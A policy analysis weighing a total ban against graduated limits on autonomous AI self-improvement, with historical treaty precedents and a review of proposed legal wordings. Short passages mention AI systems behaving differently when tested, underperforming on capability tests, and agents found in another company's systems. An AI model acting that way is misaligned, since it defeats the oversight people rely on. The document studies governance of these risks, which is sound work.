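Case-by-case review loses something from each kind of error:

(0.01 × *m* × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0.20 × 1) = 10*m* + 0.198

The two losses are equal when *m* is about 0.08. If the reviewer misses more than about 8% of dangerous projects, the ban is better. With *p* for the chance that a project is dangerous, *H* for the harm, *B* for the benefit of a safe project and *f* for the share of safe projects wrongly refused, a ban does better whenever:

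*p* × *m* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*

Whether a ban is preferable depends heavily on how much harm a dangerous project would do. If it would do 10,000 units of harm, a ban becomes preferable once the reviewer misses more than about 0.8% of dangerous projects, compared with 79% if it would do 100 units. This supports one of the better arguments for graduated limits, which is that keeping autonomous projects small, with little compute and no access to outside systems, might reduce the worst outcome enough to make an imperfect reviewer worthwhile. The argument holds only if smaller projects are less dangerous, and a small project that discovered a much better training method might be an exception.

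Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, think the miss rate is the decisive problem. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. In the example, they claim that *m* is high and that nobody knows how high. A reviewer might then do little except give dangerous projects official approval.

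Learning can change the answer. Imagine 20 requests, with a reviewer who at first misses 20% of the dangerous projects. After five requests, better methods bring this down to 2%. The expected losses are:

| Policy | Expected loss over 20 requests |
|---|---|
| Ban throughout | 19.8 |
| Review throughout, no learning | 44.0 |
| Review throughout, learning from the first five | 17.0 |
| Ban for the first five, learning by other means, then review | 10.9 |

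Review does better than a permanent ban once the reviewer learns from experience. But the best policy in the table is a temporary ban during which people learn in some other way. Learning is therefore a reason to permit the activity early only if people can't learn the same things without it.

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about serious misbehaviour, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, researchers could spend a ban studying the models they already have. But some problems might appear only when a system works for a long time without correction, and supervised research would miss them. Researchers could help answer this important question by checking whether problems found in small, contained loops could have been predicted from supervised work.

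The example assumes that companies obey, that benefits and catastrophes can be measured in the same units, and that people survive a disaster to handle the next request. If a ban drove a fifth of the dangerous projects into secret laboratories, it would add 2 units to the expected loss per request, and a reviewer with whom companies were willing to cooperate might do better than the ban. If extinction were a possible outcome, the result would depend almost entirely on the harm and probability chosen for it. The example is most useful for identifying what a person would have to believe to prefer one policy to the other.

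### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers some evidence on how people who build or study these systems see the choice. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field, Douglas and Krueger found participants through relevant papers, conference workshops and recommendations, and interviewed each for 40 to 60 minutes.

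Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The participants disagreed about red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed. This definition is broader than a ban, since the response could be an investigation or a temporary halt.

Views of the danger differed clearly by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected a fairly direct path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Opinions on red lines were less clearly divided, and the authors don't attribute support or opposition to one kind of employer. The objections quoted come from current and former company researchers and from nonprofit staff. A company researcher predicted that checking compliance would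 be "a nightmare". Another thought a fixed threshold might look silly in hindsight if AI reached it and nothing much happened. A former company researcher was more sympathetic, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

A forecaster at a nonprofit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. "Dangerous self-improvement" describes the worry well but gives an inspector nothing to measure. A score on a coding benchmark is easy to measure, but it could flag harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. A more precise threshold may also make it easier for a company to do what the law was meant to prevent without breaking it.

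This is a problem for any ban that needs a precise trigger, and at least as much of a problem for graduated limits, which usually need several triggers and a set allowance at each. A 20% cap on autonomous work can stop matching the underlying risk in all the ways a single red line can, and its drafters also have to justify the 20%. The objection is therefore a reason to revise limits regularly, but it seems a weak reason to prefer graduated limits to a ban.

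Several participants preferred mandatory reporting. According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency-based measures, but by the paper's count only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. People can support both transparency and thresholds, and reporting alone wouldn't stop anything.

The study is useful for its arguments, but it doesn't reliably show how many researchers hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. One author developed the coding categories alone, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions for its charts. Some participants may well have changed their minds since the interviews, which took place before the incidents of 2026 and before AI was writing most of the code at companies such as Anthropic.

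### Who wants what in late 2026

Bengio is the best-known scientist associated with a ban on closed loops. BOL News reports that he has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, though it doesn't quote him. In his Security Council speech, he asked for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, but did not mention such a ban. The Straits Times reported in *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* that he also told AFP the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. These positions are consistent if no developer could currently show that a closed loop is safe enough for a licence.

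MIRI's wider research ban would restrict people as well as AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, takes a more conditional position. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, a demand he credits to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. In Congress, the bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal regulation is in place.

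Häggström thinks companies should stop now, even if their competitors do not. Someone could reject this view of what a company should do without a law and still support a ban that covered everyone.

Amodei is the most prominent supporter of graduated limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research, and suggested that stricter rules might follow if the threat grew. By November he also wanted a legal speed limit on self-improvement. He still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without people. He and Bengio therefore seem to agree about the closed loop. They differ more over how much evidence a developer should need before taking the steps that lead to it.

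Critics doubt that Amodei's limits would stop companies soon enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with many of the proposals but points to the weaker bill that Anthropic promoted a month earlier. OpenAI is also closer to the graduated side. BOL News reports that it has called for safety requirements and meaningful human control, which would let it do much more automated research than it does today.

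Others object to slowing down at all. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry but thinks companies exaggerate it. In August he called pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the US offices known for long queues, and warned that it would let China win the AI race, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to build powerful models. He thought governments should regulate how people use AI instead.

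The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar criticism of Amodei's November plan. Freedom Bunker reports that he objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expected large companies with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour. These concerns are a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion, but they count more against flexible review than against a short, fixed ban, which gives officials fewer decisions to make and companies fewer to influence.

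Sacks's point about China applies to both kinds of limit, because any rule that binds only American companies could let a foreign competitor catch up. A ban would probably reduce their lead more than a short wait would. In response, Brakel argues that governments should invest now in hardware that can verify what AI developers are doing, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States.

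## Total bans and threshold bans in arms control and biotechnology

In arms control and biological research, governments and scientists have banned some activities entirely and others only above a certain size, age or level of risk. None of these cases closely matches AI research, but they offer evidence about how well each kind of ban holds up once people have reasons to get around it.

### Nuclear testing

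In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions of any size in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permitted underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country. Other countries could detect a violation in the open air by sampling the fallout. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the parties couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, which is largely why the treaty didn't ban them. Fallout dropped enormously, but the superpowers continued testing underground for almost three decades and kept developing new weapons.

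The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces how the Americans arrived at this number. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much.

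A Soviet delegate to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974* (2007) that he had expected a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and that his delegation left the number to the two leaders. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits. The Americans most likely settled on 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with their own weapons programme.

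The limit took effect only in April 1976. Until then, both countries could test large warheads, and the American prototypes were about two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. Each side assumed that the other had collected the data for its next generation of weapons. If a company knew that a cap on autonomous research would start in a year, it would have a similar incentive to run its most ambitious projects first.

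Weapon designers can't predict the force of an explosion exactly, so the treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, under what people called the "whoops" clause. The more serious dispute was about errors made by the country measuring the explosions.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded at distant stations. Their formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits waves far better, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The Americans had known about this problem since at least 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

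In 1977, an American scientific panel agreed to correct for the difference, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, tests close to the limit could look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* attributes the apparent violations to poor geological data and questionable extrapolation.

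Random error made the dispute worse. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, so estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. Half of all tests at exactly the limit would therefore appear to exceed it. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts applied the same methods to them.

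Defense Department witnesses told Congress that this uncertainty gave the Soviet Union room to cheat. But a cheat can't choose which way the error goes. A 300-kiloton test would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. Combining independent methods would also have reduced the error. If each method is accurate to within a factor of *K*, then *Z* methods together are accurate to within a factor of:

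*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

If each method is uncertain by a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. More methods would not fix the error from the rock, though, because correcting it required explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for exchanging this information, but only after ratification. The Senate held back from ratifying partly because it doubted the measurements, so the information that would have improved them didn't arrive until 1988.

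The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with a cable buried beside each explosion. In 1988, it invited Soviet scientists to observe the method in Nevada. The cable measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while readings from distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials declared that the test complied. The treaty came into force in December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making this possible.

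van der Vink and Paine believe that opponents of a total ban exaggerated the measurement problem to delay one. Neither man was neutral about seismic monitoring. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium, and Paine for an environmental group that wanted a ban. Still, they quote a former Reagan defense official who said that colleagues valued the cable method because time spent on it would stave off a complete ban.

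The threshold stayed at 150 kilotons throughout. A better treaty might have started at 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor with confidence, provided for a network that could monitor tests of 1 or 2 kilotons, and lowered the limit as the network proved reliable. But Jimmy Carter had thought the 1974 treaty a distraction from a total ban, and his successors feared that quick ratification would lead to a total ban. Meanwhile, missiles became more accurate and depended less on very large warheads, so the limit mattered less and less. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States carried out about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

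Testing stopped for largely political reasons. An accident in Kazakhstan set off a protest movement, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Moscow, Paris and the US Congress each imposed a moratorium. When negotiators began work on a permanent treaty, some nuclear powers still wanted to allow very small explosions. The Pentagon urged a limit of up to 500 tons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. France dropped its demand for a threshold on 10 August 1995, and President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. The argument over numbers ended because zero was a simple limit, which fits Schelling's idea of focal points.

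The argument moved to what counts as an explosion, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 doesn't define. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), explains that the five recognised nuclear powers all understand the treaty to rule out any self-sustaining chain reaction. Their scientists can still blow up weapon components with chemical explosives. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), thinks China and Russia may read the treaty as permitting small chain reactions.

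The zero-yield limit is also far below what the monitoring network can reliably identify. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but a country could hide a smaller one, especially by setting it off in a large cavity to muffle the signal. The treaty would allow inspectors to examine a suspicious site, but it is not in force because nine states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

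In February 2026, the US government accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the claim "outright lies". Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were far too small to identify. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the US estimated the seismic magnitude at 2.75. Nobody outside the two governments can settle the matter without an inspection.

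Such uncertainty worries countries that observe the ban strictly. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that at Senate hearings in 1999, C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if the United States kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. The physicist Sidney Drell replied that monitoring and inspections would reveal any significant testing in time to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) repeats Robinson's complaint, citing a 2020 US assessment that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield.

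The ban is under strain. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and its envoy warned in November 2026 that Moscow would answer any new tests (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion aimed at improving its ability to detect nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

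Even so, no country has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since North Korea in 2017, whereas the superpowers carried out about 500 in the 14 years before they ratified the 150-kiloton limit. The end of the Cold War and better computer simulations probably explain much of the difference, because they made tests less useful to the countries that had tested most.

### Biological and chemical weapons

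The main treaties on biological and chemical weapons are both total bans, but only the chemical treaty uses numerical thresholds to check compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Whether an agent is allowed therefore depends on what it is kept for. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The treaty sets no fixed quantities and has no inspectorate.

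The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, a huge violation that was exposed by an accident and a defector. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 told Western governments much more about the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it doubted they would catch violators and feared they would expose commercial secrets. The treaty still has no inspectorate.

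The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans weapons according to purpose, but it sets different rules for three lists of chemicals. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the most dangerous list, which includes nerve agents, for permitted uses such as testing protective equipment. For the other two lists, companies must declare their activities above set quantities, which range from one kilogram to 30 tonnes depending on the chemical. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit military sites and chemical plants.

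These quantities determine what governments must report and what inspectors examine, but they don't make small amounts of a weapon legal. Making a few grams of nerve agent to kill someone breaks the ban, even if the amount is far below a reporting threshold.

The lists have had gaps. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that none of the lists covered. The attack was still illegal because the general ban depended on a chemical's purpose. The parties added Novichoks to the strictest list the following year. Chlorine remains unlisted because industry uses so much of it. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had used it as a weapon after Syria joined the treaty. The system worked much better against declared stockpiles, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed.

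AI legislation could use the same combination. A law could forbid a closed loop at any scale, and separately require companies to report projects above a certain amount of compute or autonomous running time. If the reporting threshold were set wrongly, inspectors would have too much or too little to look at, but the error wouldn't legalise a small, dangerous project.

Limits on quantity are more useful for chemicals than for microbes. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, whereas a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. AI models are more like bacteria, since anyone with the files and enough chips can make copies. A rule that counted copies of a model would be hard to enforce, which is one reason proposals for AI treaties usually count chips.

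### Landmines

Governments first tried to make landmines safer. A 1980 agreement restricted where armies could lay them, and a 1996 revision added technical standards. Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find, equivalent to 8 grams of iron. Of the mines that armies scattered from aircraft or by artillery, at least 90% had to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days.

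These thresholds were precise but hard to enforce. Inspectors could not easily establish a production run's failure rate by examining a minefield, and the rules left older designs in use during long transition periods. Campaigners and several governments thought the 1996 revision was far too weak, so in 1997 they negotiated the Ottawa treaty outside the usual forum. The treaty bans all use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

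The Ottawa treaty has no inspectorate either, but mines leave evidence because people step on them and clearance teams dig them up and identify the type. A network of campaign groups has published yearly reports on each country's behaviour since 1999. A total ban made monitoring much simpler, because any new anti-personnel mine laid by a member's army was evidence of a violation, however well it was designed.

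The treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Armies can still keep anti-vehicle mines, including some that explode if someone tries to move them, and devices that a soldier sets off by hand. Governments have disagreed for years about whether the treaty bans anti-vehicle mines that a pedestrian could trigger.

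More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made it riskier for members to go without mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't provide for this.

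The five governments followed the legal procedure for leaving, which required six months' notice. They left because they thought mines would help defend a long border against Russia. Many members had seen little military value in mines when they signed, and the ban held well among them for over two decades, but it weakened once some members wanted mines again.

### Genetic engineering and the 14-day limit

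In biology, scientists have usually started with a strict rule and then loosened it. In July 1974, a group of researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing viruses might escape and infect people.

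The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976. They assigned each permitted experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed facility, and required riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines still prohibited a few kinds of experiment and limited some cultures to 10 litres.

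The NIH enforced its guidelines mainly through local committees and the threat of losing funding, but this enforcement had limits. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, but most people learned of the incident months later from a journalist. The guidelines bound researchers with federal funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

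The NIH relaxed the rules in steps from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval. It did so partly because of evidence from experiments. In one study, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria inside a high-containment laboratory and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Commercial interest and the wish to avoid legislation also contributed.

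Asilomar is probably the best precedent for graduated limits, but its success depended on scientists being able to test the danger safely under containment, and on the danger turning out to be small. We can't tell from this case whether the same committees would have tightened the rules in time if the danger had been large. A contained experiment with autonomous AI research would also be harder to interpret, because an AI system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

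In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers should not grow human embryos beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Not everyone thought this moment had moral importance, but anyone could tell whether an embryo had passed the limit by counting the days. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

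For decades, the limit barely affected scientists' work, since they couldn't keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, two teams reported growing them for 12 to 13 days and stopping because of the limit. Scientists soon began asking for more time. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work and recommended case-by-case review instead. In late 2024, Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, which would require a change in the law.

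British inspectors can check licences and laboratory records, but nobody outside the building can see that an embryo has reached day 15. A limit counted in days is also hard to apply to newer techniques. Scientists can now use stem cells, without fertilising an egg, to build structures that resemble embryos at a fairly late stage. These structures have no day zero, so regulators have had to write separate rules for them.

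Anthropic and OpenAI both say that no closed loop exists yet, so a ban on closed loops would begin much as the 14-day limit did, by prohibiting something no one had done. That is a good reason to adopt the ban early, while companies have nothing to give up. But compliance in the first few years would be weak evidence that the ban worked. Compliance would be harder once a company could close the loop and expected to benefit from it, and by then companies might have techniques that the original definition didn't cover.

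### Gain-of-function research and mirror life

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus more infectious or more deadly to study how a pandemic might start. The US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets and after several safety lapses at federal laboratories.

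The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted about half of them, including work to develop animal models of disease. It covered only federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A funding agency had to refer a project for extra scrutiny if it could reasonably expect the work to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Only a handful of projects reached the review committee. This could mean that there was little dangerous work, or that the people deciding what to refer read the definition narrowly. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because they rarely saw the decisions not to refer a project.

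One grant illustrates the difficulty of reporting thresholds. In 2016, the NIH let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance continue work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan on condition that it stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had disclosed the data in a routine progress report in 2018. The NIH also said the viruses were too genetically distant to have caused Covid-19. The threshold was clear, but the NIH relied on EcoHealth to notice when it had been crossed and was slow to check.

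The threshold for restricting this research has kept changing. In May 2024, the government announced a wider policy that covered more pathogens and made institutions responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. Researchers therefore faced a pause, a review, a planned expansion of that review and another pause, with somewhat different definitions each time.

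Mirror life is a simpler case so far, because nobody has made it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread because few natural predators could digest them. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror cells.

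"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommended that scientists not make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. It also recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could be used in longer-lasting drugs. This looks a lot like a ban on AI systems developing AI in a closed loop that still allows research supervised by humans. In both cases, permitted research can bring the banned result closer. For example, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins would be useful for making drugs, but would also be a major step toward a mirror bacterium.

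The authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. No inspectors enforce the call, so it depends on scientists and funders choosing to cooperate. It could succeed mainly because few people want a mirror bacterium for its own sake, and many of the medical benefits should be available without one.

### How closely AI research resembles these cases

Some of these lines were easier to enforce partly because they involved things that could be counted, events that outsiders could see, or activities that had little value to the people who had to give them up.

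| Activity | What inspectors can count | What outsiders can see | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Explosions and their size | Seismic waves, except from very small tests | High in the Cold War, lower afterwards |
| Biological weapons | Very little, because microbes multiply | Outbreaks of disease | Low for most governments |
| Chemical weapons | Stocks, factories and listed chemicals | Attacks and some factories | Low for most governments |
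| Landmines | Mines | Mines and injuries | Low for most members until 2022 |
| Embryo research | Days | Almost nothing | Low until 2016 |
| Gain-of-function research | Proposals and grants | Published results | High for a small number of laboratories |
| Automated AI research | Chips and large training runs | Large data centres | Very high |

AI research does depend on something that can be counted, the chips it runs on. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that a common AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. He estimates that about three factories make the essential part of nearly all such chips. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*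 would rely on chips being countable to limit the size of training runs.

But an inspector can't learn from a chip count who decided to start a training run, or whether anyone understood the change an AI system had made to it. The same chips can serve customers, run supervised experiments or run a closed loop. Scher calls verification of a ban on AI research one of the weak points of his plan. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's internal records rather than distant sensors, much as British inspectors of embryo research rely on a laboratory's records.

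A compute limit could also become outdated, as the 150-kiloton limit did when missiles became more accurate. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so developers can do more every year within a fixed limit on computing power. A limit on the number of days embryos can be cultured can become outdated too, but AI algorithms have been improving much faster than embryo culture did.

The largest difference is that outsiders can detect a nuclear test, because the explosion sends out seismic waves whether or not the testing country wants it to. A closed loop could run inside an ordinary data centre without any signal that an outsider would recognise, and the outside world might learn about it only after something went wrong. That is roughly how the Sverdlovsk leak revealed Soviet anthrax, and how Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's agents in its systems in July 2026. Because an accident could be irreversible,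 a rule that relies on accidents to reveal violations is a poor safeguard.

AI research is also worth far more to those who would have to give it up than most of the activities in the table. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and that the abilities that make AI dangerous are largely the ones that make it useful. When governments agreed to restrict CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, the market for them was about $10 billion. Scher compares this with the chipmaker Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The size of a market and the value of a company's shares aren't directly comparable, and he guesses that the AI industry is more like 30 times as large as the CFC market was. Even then, a ban on AI research would cost much more than the CFC restrictions, and its opponents could spend much more money fighting it.

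Scher thinks one difference between nuclear weapons and AI favours an AI ban. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would harm its owner as well. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat. Many developers, however, expect to control what they build, and a government that shared their confidence would still see a large advantage in building superintelligence first.

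A company's incentive to break a ban on closed loops depends on how much it would gain by removing the last human decisions from AI research that is already heavily automated. If people spent an hour approving a training run that took two months, removing that approval would save almost no time. Removing human review might save a great deal of time if thousands of small decisions each waited a day for a reviewer. A ban is likely to hold better when the required human decisions are few and quick, although those decisions may then be less careful.

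The choice of cases can easily determine the lesson. Someone who favours a total ban can cite nuclear testing since 1996 and, against graduated limits, the 220 American tests under the 150-kiloton limit. Someone who favours graduated limits can cite Asilomar and, against total bans, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The lesson also depends on when a case is judged. The Ottawa treaty looked like a much clearer success in 2015 than it does after the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026.

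Treaties also exist only where enough governments were willing to sign them, and governments are most willing to ban what they don't need. A list of treaties therefore makes bans look easier to agree on than they are, because it leaves out the proposals that failed. It could also make bans look better obeyed than they are, because violations that stay secret aren't counted. The disputes over the nuclear threshold may make thresholds look worse than they are, because American governments that didn't want further restrictions had reasons to prolong those disputes.

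The pairs aren't clean experiments either. The zero-yield treaty followed decades of work on how to monitor tests under weaker rules, and the Ottawa ban drew support from people whom the 1996 landmine standards had disappointed. Nobody knows whether governments would have accepted either ban if they had tried it first. Scher draws a fairly modest conclusion from such precedents, that governments have done similar things before, and warns that this doesn't make an AI treaty easy.

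## Wording a ban on unapproved self-improvement

The 1996 test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions without defining them, and governments still argue about what it allows. Self-improvement is much harder to define than an explosion. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed various wordings for a ban on self-improvement or something close to it. These wordings differ enough that the same laboratory work could be routine under one and a crime under another.

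### What each text forbids

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things no AI system should do. Under the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

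The part about new systems matters because a model rarely improves itself literally. Instead, it helps train a different model that later replaces it, and a company could argue that this isn't *self*-improvement. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" covers most of these cases. But if a model trains a successor that is twice as good at AI research and worse at law, languages and medicine, whether the rule applies depends on which abilities somebody tests.

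"Be able to" is harder to apply. It could mean that the model must lack the skill to improve itself, or that its developer must block its access to the computers and files it would need. An inspector can check whether access is blocked, but proving that a model lacks a skill is much harder, since a model that has the skill may still do badly on a test.

Later in 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for holding off superintelligence for 20 years. Its principle on self-improvement is "no AIs improving AIs". This wording makes no exception for improvements that a person has approved.

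The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI would limit computing power instead. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations by a chip). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. Both the computing limits and the research restrictions would apply whether people or AI systems do the work.

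Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. The bill would limit both what AI can do and the computing power used to train it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations.

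The sponsors' description of what they wanted to ban changed over three weeks. In a press release on 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, the definition covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covered systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, regardless of how they perform elsewhere.

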